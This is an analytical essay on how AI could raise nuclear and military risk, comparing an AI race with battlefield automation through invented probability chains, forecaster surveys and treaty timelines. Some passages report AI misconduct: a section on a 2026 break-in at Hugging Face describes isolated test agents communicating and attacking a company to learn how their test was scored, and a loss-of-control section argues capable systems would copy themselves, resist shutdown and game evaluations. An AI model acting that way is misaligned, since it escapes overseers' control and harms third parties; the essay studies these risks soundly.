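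How strong this self-interest is depends on how safe a government feels. Suppose a state considers a machine that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed. The machine might make a surprise attack less likely, but it might also start a war by mistake. Let a be the yearly chance of a surprise attack without the machine, r the share of that risk the machine removes, and e the yearly chance that it starts a war by mistake. If the two kinds of war would be equally bad, the machine makes the state safer only if

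a × r > e.

A state with hidden submarines might put a at 1 in 10,000. If the machine halved that risk, it would have to cause a war by mistake less than once in 20,000 years to be worth having, and no engineer could promise that. A state that feared for its whole arsenal might put a at 1 in 100. The limit would then be one mistaken war in 200 years, which a frightened government might accept. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the United States and China can keep their 2024 promise, and why one of them might break it if the other's lead in AI made it doubt that its submarines were still hidden.

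Battlefield weapons are a harder case, because a government that delegates decisions to machines may gain an advantage over one that does not. Suppose delegation raises a navy's chance of winning a battle from 50 to 70 per cent if its enemy keeps people in control, and from 30 to 50 per cent if the enemy has also delegated. Either way, it gains 20 points. Suppose also that delegation causes accidents, whether or not the battle takes place, and that their harm equals 2 per cent of what is at stake in the battle. A government that thinks the chance of battle is 1 in 20 expects to gain 1 per cent from delegating and lose 2 per cent, so it keeps people in control. If it thinks the chance is above 1 in 10, it expects to gain more than it loses by delegating.

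The rule would therefore hold only in quiet years, when it matters least, because a government can change the setting within minutes and has no need to break the rule until a crisis. Its rival knows this and may delegate first. If both delegate, their chances return to 50 per cent each, and both now risk accidents.

The calculation leaves out one reason for restraint. An accident during a crisis could start the war that the government still hopes to avoid, so an accident would do more harm as the danger of battle rose. Commanders who expect to fight within hours may give this less weight than the leaders above them. That is a good reason for leaders, rather than the commander on the spot, to decide whether to delegate.

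### Rules whose breach anyone can see

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer USS *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. In 1972 the two navies adopted rules to prevent this in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships had to keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals and warn of dangerous exercises. Crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. By one common estimate, serious incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s.

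The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at his ship. It also did not limit how many ships either side built or where they sailed. Both navies wanted to keep shadowing each other without a minor collision starting a war.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed something similar for autonomous weapons in a 2021 paper for CNAS. Their International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other countries' forces. They also suggested marking these systems so others can recognize them, keeping them out of sensitive areas, sharing information about how militaries test them, and banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

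Rules like these have the advantage that nobody needs to determine who is in control. If an autonomous boat must stay 500 metres from foreign warships, a warship's crew can measure the distance without knowing whether a sailor or a program steered the boat. Such a rule would also reduce flash escalation, since machines that keep their distance have fewer chances to trigger hostile responses from each other. A program may even follow the rule more reliably than a young officer, who might take risks to impress a superior.

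The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered ships and aircraft with crews, and the risk to their lives encouraged care. Without crews, governments may take more risks but also be less angry when something goes wrong. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed systems might therefore cause more incidents, each less likely to lead to war. Marking these systems would help, because a government can react calmly to losing a drone only if it knows that nobody was on board.

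The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but these have worked less well than the US-Soviet rules. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. China objected to the American ship's presence there, so risking a collision was part of its message. A rule on safe distances works only if both sides care more about avoiding a collision than about making their point.

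Cyberspace also has no equivalent of a gun barrel. A victim may not know that an intrusion happened or who was behind it. Rules of this sort therefore do least to prevent flash escalation in cyberspace, which is the fastest kind.

### What use limits leave alone

None of these measures would slow the race for strategic superiority, because a country could accept all of them and still build the AI that its rival most fears. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and needed careful watching, but VOA also quotes him opposing anything that would "control or stifle" it. Bessent presented the American lead as a defence, saying that dangerous Chinese models were already carrying out cyberattacks.

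The limits would also allow armed forces to keep automating. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would not prevent that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their enemies. If both militaries succeed, people will have less time to exercise whatever control their governments have promised.

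The war in Ukraine adds pressure to automate. According to RBC-Ukraine, operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one by hand. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, though they say a person will still decide on strikes. Because jamming can cut the link to that person, commanders have to choose between drones that turn back when the link is lost and drones that finish the attack on their own.

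Targeting staff face similar time pressure even when a person approves every strike. Antena 3 reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war. According to a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with a cell of about 20 people. Each person would have about 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks or other work.

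## Which danger is more likely to end in catastrophe?

A government that could win agreement on only one kind of limit would want to know which danger is more likely to end in nuclear war. Neither danger has led to nuclear war, so the historical record can't settle the question. An analyst can instead split each danger into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates. The result will be only as reliable as the estimates, but working through the steps shows which estimates the ranking depends on.

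### Two chains of probabilities

For the race to end in nuclear war, a rival must come to believe that the leader will soon have a decisive strategic advantage, the rival must attack because of that belief, and the attack must turn nuclear. The risk from military use depends on the number of serious crises between nuclear-armed states, the chance that AI drives escalation in one of them, and the chance that this escalation turns nuclear. The six inputs below cover the next ten years and are all invented.

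| Danger | First input | Second input | Third input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% chance that a rival thinks the lead will be decisive | 5% chance that it then attacks | 20% chance that the attack turns nuclear | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.3% |
| Military use | 4 crises | 2% chance in each that AI drives escalation | 2% chance that the escalation turns nuclear | 4 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.16% |

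The third input is ten times higher for the race because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres would be an attack on its homeland, while most clashes between ships and drones would stop well short of that.

On these inputs, the race is nearly twice as dangerous as military use. But if the chance of a preventive attack is 1 per cent instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe from the race falls to 0.06 per cent, and military use becomes more than twice as dangerous. The two are equally dangerous when the chance of an attack is about 2.7 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance when the event has no close precedent, and RAND's judgement that a preventive attack is unlikely is consistent with both. Giving the two figures equal weight puts the chance of an attack at 3 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from the race at 0.18 per cent, almost the same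 as for military use.

The chance of an attack also depends on who is advising the leader. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which American hawks wanted the option most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted the option with the lowest risk of nuclear war. Two governments could therefore agree on every number in the table and still act differently.

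Multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. If each input could be three times too high or too low, the race figure could range from about 0.01 to 8 per cent, and the military figure from about 0.006 to 4 per cent.

The number of crises is one of the few inputs for which there is any evidence. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports predictions by professional forecasters from Metaculus, a platform that scores people on their accuracy. In 2022 they put the chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between American and Chinese forces before 2028 at 19 per cent. At a steady rate, that is about 0.4 incidents in ten years. Four crises therefore makes sense only if we include those in which nobody dies and those between other nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan.

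### Estimates of nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 nuclear specialists, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 10 per cent among 401 members of the American public. The specialists and superforecasters typically spent about nine hours on two surveys and wrote out their reasons. The specialists still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Very few participants came from East Asia, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in the United States and China.

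An earlier forecasting tournament produced roughly similar figures for a much larger disaster, in which nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least a tenth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the tournament, held in 2022 with 169 forecasters. The median estimate of the probability of such a disaster by 2050 was 3.4 per cent among 12 nuclear specialists and about 1.8 per cent among 88 superforecasters.

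Williams and colleagues also asked about three ways a nuclear weapon might go off outside a test. A detonation is deliberate if a state attacks with an accurate picture of the situation. It is inadvertent if a state mistakenly believes it is under attack and retaliates. It is accidental if a weapon explodes without an order from the leadership. These terms differ from the ones Horowitz and colleagues use for escalation. A detonation would have been inadvertent if Petrov's superiors had believed a false alarm and retaliated.

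| Event before 2030 | Chance, specialists | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on the risk of catastrophe by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 times as high (specialists), 6.7 times (superforecasters) |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times as high (both groups) |
| Accidental detonation | 1.0% | 0.05% | No change (both groups) |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough sense of scale. The specialists estimated that a deliberate detonation would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5 to about 20 per cent, and an inadvertent one to about 15 per cent. Weighted by their likelihood, the two routes are almost equal, at about 0.2 per cent each. On the superforecasters' answers, the deliberate route is about ten times as important. The two groups differ over the ranking as well as the size of the risk. Neither route is specific to AI, and the deliberate one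 includes attacks unrelated to a technological race.

The two invented chains stop when a war turns nuclear, but the forecasters expect most nuclear attacks to kill fewer than 10 million people. After adjusting for this, the two AI dangers together make up only 3 to 6 per cent of the total risk for the decade, whichever group's answers one uses. Either the invented inputs are too low, or AI would add fairly little to a risk that nuclear-armed states already run. The inputs could be too low, because the forecasts date from 2024, when governments had less reason to worry about either danger.

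### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about a different kind of disaster, in which future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the project's latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of such a disaster was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

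This 10 per cent and the 5 per cent for nuclear war do not show that AI is twice as dangerous, because the AI question has no deadline, covers every route to disaster whether or not states are racing, and includes outcomes in which people survive without power. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The same researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098.

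Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and its survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. In other settings, self-selection can raise estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5 per cent.

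In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest at the race, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, also a safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). These are informed opinions, but none comes from a method that anyone could check.

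This worry now extends beyond a few campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, a researcher could support that policy while thinking a disaster quite unlikely.

### Why loss of control could put the race first

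Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: losing it, setting off a war, and losing control of superintelligence. They think the third could be far worse than the other two.

Their argument starts from how developers train AI systems. Rewarding good behaviour does not tell a developer why the system behaves well, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training and quite different behaviour in use. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. And almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a very capable system would have reason to copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of switching it off.

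A race would make this more likely by cutting the time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubled the speed of development, each generation of AI would be in use for half as long before the next replaced it, so researchers would have half the time to study it and get half as much help from it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value, because they help only if the developer is willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues add that racing states would share less safety research, and that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

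Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing frontier development would slow safety research too. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. That would require a long enough lead and a government that chose caution while its rival was catching up. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country several years ahead might choose caution, but the argument weakens as the race gets closer.

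When we compare loss of control with the two chains, we should count only the risk that racing adds, since a slower effort could also lose control. Suppose the chance of losing control within ten years is 2 per cent without a race and 3 per cent with one. The extra percentage point is more than three times the 0.3 per cent chance of nuclear war in the race chain. Even if the chance of a preventive attack is only 1 per cent, racing would be as likely to end in catastrophe as military use if it added just 0.1 of a percentage point to the risk of losing control.

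The comparison becomes more lopsided if we weigh outcomes by deaths. A 0.16 per cent chance of a war that kills 500 million people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points adds 830,000. Anyone who counts this way and believes that racing adds something to the risk of extinction will put the race first, almost regardless of their view of preventive war.

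### Why military use might come first

The case for military use as the likelier danger is that it requires fewer assumptions. Armed forces already use AI to choose targets, crises already happen, and a false alarm could start a war even if nobody believed in superintelligence. The race scenario requires a rival to think that a lead in AI will be decisive, which may never happen. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the narrative that China is trying to win.

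Military AI could also affect more conflicts. When Williams and colleagues asked where a nuclear catastrophe would most likely begin, participants put Russia and NATO first but spread the risk fairly evenly across that rivalry and four others: China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Only one of these rivalries is between the two leading AI powers, but automated weapons and warning systems could make any of the five more dangerous.

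The nuclear specialists' views on policy support the same conclusion. Of six measures, the two most popular were a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis and reviews of each country's safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use. The median specialist thought the first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent and the second by 20 per cent, while the superforecasters expected cuts of 15 and 10 per cent. Both measures mainly address accidents and misunderstandings, so the specialists seem to think that such mistakes account for a large part of the danger. One fear behind the race is that missile submarines will become easier to detect, but the median forecast did not change when participants were asked to suppose this. That is a much weaker supposition than an AI that could find all the submarines at once.

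The race might also end while crises continue. If the 0.3 per cent covers the whole race and crises still occur at four per decade, the cumulative military danger reaches the same level after about 19 years.

How much AI will be involved in those crises is uncertain, partly because governments hide it. In 2022, the Metaculus team gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. It gave China a 15 per cent chance. One forecaster put the chance of building such systems at 70 per cent for China and 60 per cent for the United States, but thought China much less likely to be found out. The team's low forecasts may therefore reflect the chance that governments will hide these systems more than the chance that they won't build them.

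This case is weakest at the second and third steps of its chain. Reiter's finding that states very rarely start pre-emptive wars suggests that most alarms and clashes will not lead to war, and the results of the wargames with language models varied too much between set-ups to be used to estimate a probability.

### Doubts about both

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that claims about extinction are hard to prove or disprove, and that science depends on being able to test claims this way. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues in the same piece that designing a lethal virus is only the start. He says making one requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and a single mistake can ruin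 it.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. His reply shows that this is possible but gives no reason to think it likely. Xing's point is a good argument against a particular story about a plague. It does less to weaken the general fear, since a system could escape human control without killing anyone that way.

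Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, since viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. That is true, but many threats that never existed were hard to imagine too. The calculation with 8.3 billion people has the same weakness, because a probability of 0.01 per cent that nobody can check outweighs everything else in the comparison. A government would be wise to take such a risk seriously, but it should be wary of a ranking that depends on the fourth decimal place of a probability.

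Forecasts of nuclear war are also disputed. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. This is weak evidence against the forecast, which implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack. But participants in the 2024 survey who gave low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably take a large exchange against major cities. The same evidence counts against both AI chains, since both end with a leader deciding to use nuclear weapons or a system using them after many safeguards have failed.

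### How the race makes crises more dangerous

The two chains are also linked, because a race would raise every input in the military chain. The comparison makes sense only if they are separate.

Racing would reduce testing. Abiri describes how officials and companies use the race to argue against safety rules, and cites Vice President Vance's 2025 warning that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Armed forces under the same pressure would be tempted to put targeting and warning software into service after fewer trials. Suppose this doubled the chance that AI drives escalation in a crisis.

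A race would also make governments worry about losing their nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such states to move towards hair-trigger alert, where they must take even doubtful signs of an attack seriously. Launch on warning would be the obvious choice for a government that expected its missiles to be destroyed on the ground. Suppose these postures doubled the chance that escalation turns nuclear.

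Finally, a race would create crises of its own. If a rival sabotaged a data centre, the victim would have to decide whether the attack was limited to AI or was the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues add that after a hidden cyberattack, a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides could expect to win. Suppose sabotage added two crises over the decade.

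| What the race changes | Crises | AI drives escalation | Escalation turns nuclear | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Less testing | 4 | 4% | 2% | 0.32% |
| Also, launch on warning | 4 | 4% | 4% | 0.64% |
| Also, sabotage of data centres | 6 | 4% | 4% | 0.96% |

These inputs are invented, like the earlier ones, but modest changes to each make the military danger six times as large. Five-sixths of that danger would then be due to the race. That share could be counted under either the race or military use, because slowing the race would remove it, and so would restrictions on use that armed forces actually followed.

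Battlefield events can also influence the race for strategic superiority. If one army's automated forces won a quick and lopsided victory, other governments would find it easier to believe that a lead in AI is decisive.

Even without these links, multiplying averages understates the danger when bad conditions tend to occur together. Suppose the next decade is equally likely to be calm or tense, and that every input is half its average value in a calm decade and one and a half times its average in a tense one. The military figure is then 0.02 per cent in a calm decade and 0.54 per cent in a tense one, for an average of 0.28 per cent rather than 0.16. The race figure rises by the same proportion, from 0.3 to about 0.53 per cent. The ranking is unchanged, but nearly all the risk from both dangers comes from the possibility of a tense decade.

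### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their abilities. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

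The break-in fits neither chain, because no government had decided anything and no armed force was involved. It is closer to the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear, and they cite the investigations of it as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. But the incident was small and recoverable, and the agents were pursuing a test score and did not escape for good, so it is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

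Neither compute caps nor use restrictions were designed to prevent this kind of break-in. A compute cap restricts the training of new models, and these agents were already good enough to break into a company. Even a cap as low as the one in the MIRI draft would probably have prevented the break-in only if it had been in force before OpenAI trained the agents. Use restrictions apply to armed forces, not to a company's tests. Rules on how laboratories isolate and monitor their agents would have been more relevant, and a government could adopt them without limiting what anyone trains.

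The incident could still have become an international crisis if the victim had been a Chinese AI company. A break-in by an American laboratory's agents would have looked much like the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attempt. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If Beijing had asked during that week, Washington could have sincerely but wrongly denied that the attack came from an American laboratory.

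## When must each kind of limit be in place?

A government that cannot tell which danger is greater can still ask which limit has the earlier deadline. If two navies adopt a rule for autonomous ships after several collisions, the rule can still prevent the next one. But if a compute cap took effect after one country had built the systems its rival feared, those systems would keep running and the engineers would still know how to build them.

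The deadline for a compute limit is therefore stricter and harder to identify. The limit has to start before AI-driven research lets a small lead grow quickly, while inspectors can still detect large training runs and neither government is sure of winning.

### Why the danger of attack peaks before the advantage exists

Early in a race, an attack would probably set the leader back, but few rivals would think the lead justified a war. Later the threat would be clear, but by then the leader may have copied its models to many places, buried its data centres or acquired weapons that make an attack hopeless.

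Suppose the rival would lose 0.8 of everything at stake if it were dominated, and 0.2 if it attacked. Attacking is worthwhile only if it reduces the rival's expected loss from domination by more than 0.2.

| Stage of the race | Rival's belief that the lead will be decisive | Chance that an attack would stop it | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps human researchers | 10% | 80% | 0.06 |
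| AI research visibly speeds up | 50% | 60% | 0.24 |
| The leader is far ahead | 90% | 20% | 0.14 |
| The leader has a decisive advantage | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The rival attacks only when research visibly speeds up. I invented the numbers, but the danger will peak somewhere in the middle as long as leaders come to believe in the threat while an attack could still work. Rendall and colleagues likewise think preventive war would be especially likely if a government could see its rival's best AI systems going through an intelligence explosion.

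The danger of attack may return after one state has built AGI, since Burdette and Demelash judged a state more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A cap that came early enough would remove both motives, but once a state had a monopoly, negotiators would have to persuade it to give that up.

Governments would have to make the sacrifices a cap requires in the first stage, when they think the threat unlikely. A rival that puts the chance of domination at 10 per cent expects to lose 8 per cent of the stakes by doing nothing, so it has no reason to accept a cap that requires it to give up more than that. By the time it fears domination enough to accept a more demanding cap, it may also be willing to attack.

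### While both governments could still lose

The leader is probably the harder one to persuade. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth nothing, while a cap would give each state 0.5. Racing also costs each state c, which covers the money and the risk of disaster. A state that gives itself a chance w of winning prefers the cap if

0.5 > w − c.

If c is 0.15, a state signs as long as it puts its chance of winning below 65 per cent. If it takes the risk of disaster more seriously and puts c at 0.3, it signs as long as that chance is below 80 per cent. Overconfidence could also block the cap. If c was 0.15 and two governments each thought they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, neither would sign, although they could not both be right.

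US officials sound confident in their country's lead. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that the United States was ahead and China second, and The Straits Times reported that Bessent called China "probably many years behind" in chips. Some Chinese lab leaders seem to agree. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had complained openly about their lack of compute, and that some had said they might never catch up.

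China's leaders may not be frightened enough to want a cap either. In the same article Scott Kennedy, who studies China's economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that the Chinese see several races and care most about putting AI to work in factories and services. Remler doubts that this is a choice and thinks China has fallen behind. American negotiators also worry that China will plead weakness to get easier terms, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Even an equal cap would require a larger sacrifice from the leader, which has more chips to leave idle.

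### While inspectors can still see the training

Compute limits work best while progress depends on huge training runs, and the newest evidence suggests that this dependence may be weakening. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and they attributed most of it to help from AI.

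Compute may still drive much of the underlying progress, but if the extra speed comes from better methods, a cap on chips restrains a shrinking part of what a laboratory can do. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability had been falling to a third of its previous level each year, and AI doubled the pace, so that it fell to a ninth. A developer obeying the MIRI cap could then match DeepSeek-R1 in under eight months instead of 15.

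The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute METR's explanation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports their finding that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, limits on what laboratories can buy would stay effective for longer.

The supply of chips is also changing. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own chip industry. An inspectorate that planned to track chips from a few factories in Taiwan would also need access to factories in China.

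Some of the preparation is the same wherever the cap is set. Governments could count their chips now and start testing inspection equipment, much of which does not exist yet. This work has the earliest deadline because governments cannot rush it once a crisis begins.

### The cost of drawing a line too early

A government that proposed a cap tomorrow would have to explain why it had chosen 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁵. Nobody knows where the danger starts, and admitting this will not persuade a company that has trained several models above the cap without a disaster. Frudd reports that Trump has said he would accept reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If officials set a cap early and raised it whenever a company complained, nobody would take it seriously by the time it mattered.

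Waiting would bring better evidence, but governments might not get to see it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A threshold that both the United States and China could accept would have to depend on the facts that each country's companies most want to hide from the other country.

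Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, prefers graded responses over a fixed red line. A graded agreement might begin with regular reports on how much of a laboratory's research AI does, add visits by the other side's inspectors once that share passes half, and require a halt only when people no longer direct the work. This would let governments start before agreeing on where the danger lies, and it suits a technology that advances gradually. It also partly answers the complaint that nobody can say when MAIM's red line has been crossed.

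The weakness is that every grade needs its own measurement, and a laboratory could stay just below each one. If progress were very fast, AI systems might pass several grades between meetings, so the responses would have to start automatically unless both governments agreed to waive them. I suspect neither government would like this, since they would give up control over the timing.

### Why a late use restriction still helps

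Armed forces become dependent on automation gradually. A purchase contract determines whether a drone can wait for approval and whether it records who gave that approval. Headquarters then cut staff as automation speeds up their work. A headquarters planned to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with 20 people would need about 167 if each decision took ten minutes. Officers who have only chosen targets with software would also need retraining before they could check its choices. A rule that would add a few lines to a contract today could require thousands of staff in ten years.

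The United States is early in this process, when limits are easier to impose. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a new command buys its equipment and writes its doctrine in its first years. That June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills that Frudd describes as meant to preserve human accountability and protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed either.

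Missing this moment would do harm, but later limits could still help. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks that required a code to use American nuclear weapons in Europe, although the first of those weapons had arrived in 1954. The Incidents at Sea Agreement came after years of collisions and still seems to have reduced them. Kennedy needed no foreign agreement to put locks on American weapons, so his case is weaker evidence about treaties than about technical safeguards.

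A crisis could come in any year, so the risk from delay builds up steadily. If there are four serious crises a decade, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one is about one in three in any given year and about 55 per cent within two years. A government that signs two years late has run that risk, but the rule protects it from then on.

### How long agreements take

| Agreement | Starting point | Result | Time |
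|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Talks open, November 1969 | May 1972 | 2½ years |
| US–China nuclear statement | Woodside summit, November 2023 | November 2024 | 1 year |
| US–China incident channel | Woodside summit, November 2023 | September 2026, with the details still open | Nearly 3 years |
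| Rules on autonomous weapons | CCW members agree to discuss them, November 2013 | End of 2028 at the earliest | 15 years |

CNAS describes the work behind the 2024 nuclear statement as "a year of grinding diplomacy", even though neither side found the promise painful. The talks on autonomous weapons had lasted 13 years when the November 2026 conference extended them by two more. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews.

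Lack of interest explains much of the delay. At the Woodside summit in California, Xi's delegation already wanted an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan says the incoming Trump team did not seem particularly interested when he urged it to continue the talks. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at breaking into computer systems, and the two governments agreed on the channel within about five months.

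Counting on another shock to produce a compute limit would be risky. Tan argues that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would not slow a race in which the winner still takes nearly everything. Mythos fits his argument so far, because it led to a way to report accidents but no agreement to slow down.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 may be the quickest precedent for a compute cap. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had argued about inspections since 1958. In July 1963 they set aside underground tests, which outsiders could not reliably tell from earthquakes, and agreed on a text banning all other tests in under two weeks. Countries might also agree quickly on a cap that covered only training runs at sites large enough for satellites to find, because it would avoid the hardest inspection disputes. But it would leave runs at smaller sites unrestricted, as the test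 ban did with underground tests, and both superpowers went on to test more bombs underground than they ever had above ground.

A full treaty would take much longer. If talks on the MIRI draft opened in January 2027 and took as long as those on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, governments would sign in mid-2029. Inspectors would then need up to two more years to find the smallest groups of chips.

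### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published the most alarming recent forecast five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

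METR's report was their biggest reason. They took it to mean that AI by itself was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. They then kept only the model's scenarios that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A model that gave such low odds to what they believe has already happened is a doubtful guide to next year, and they say they could not establish why it had gone wrong.

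People who share their worries are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most of the AI safety community still expects the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

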